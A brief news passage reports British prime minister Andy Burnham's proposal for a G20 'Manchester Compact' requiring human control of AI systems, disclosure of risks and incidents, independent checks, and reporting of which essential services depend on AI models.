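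On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government proposes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact could require companies to disclose which essential services rely on their models, and how long those services have shown they can run without them.
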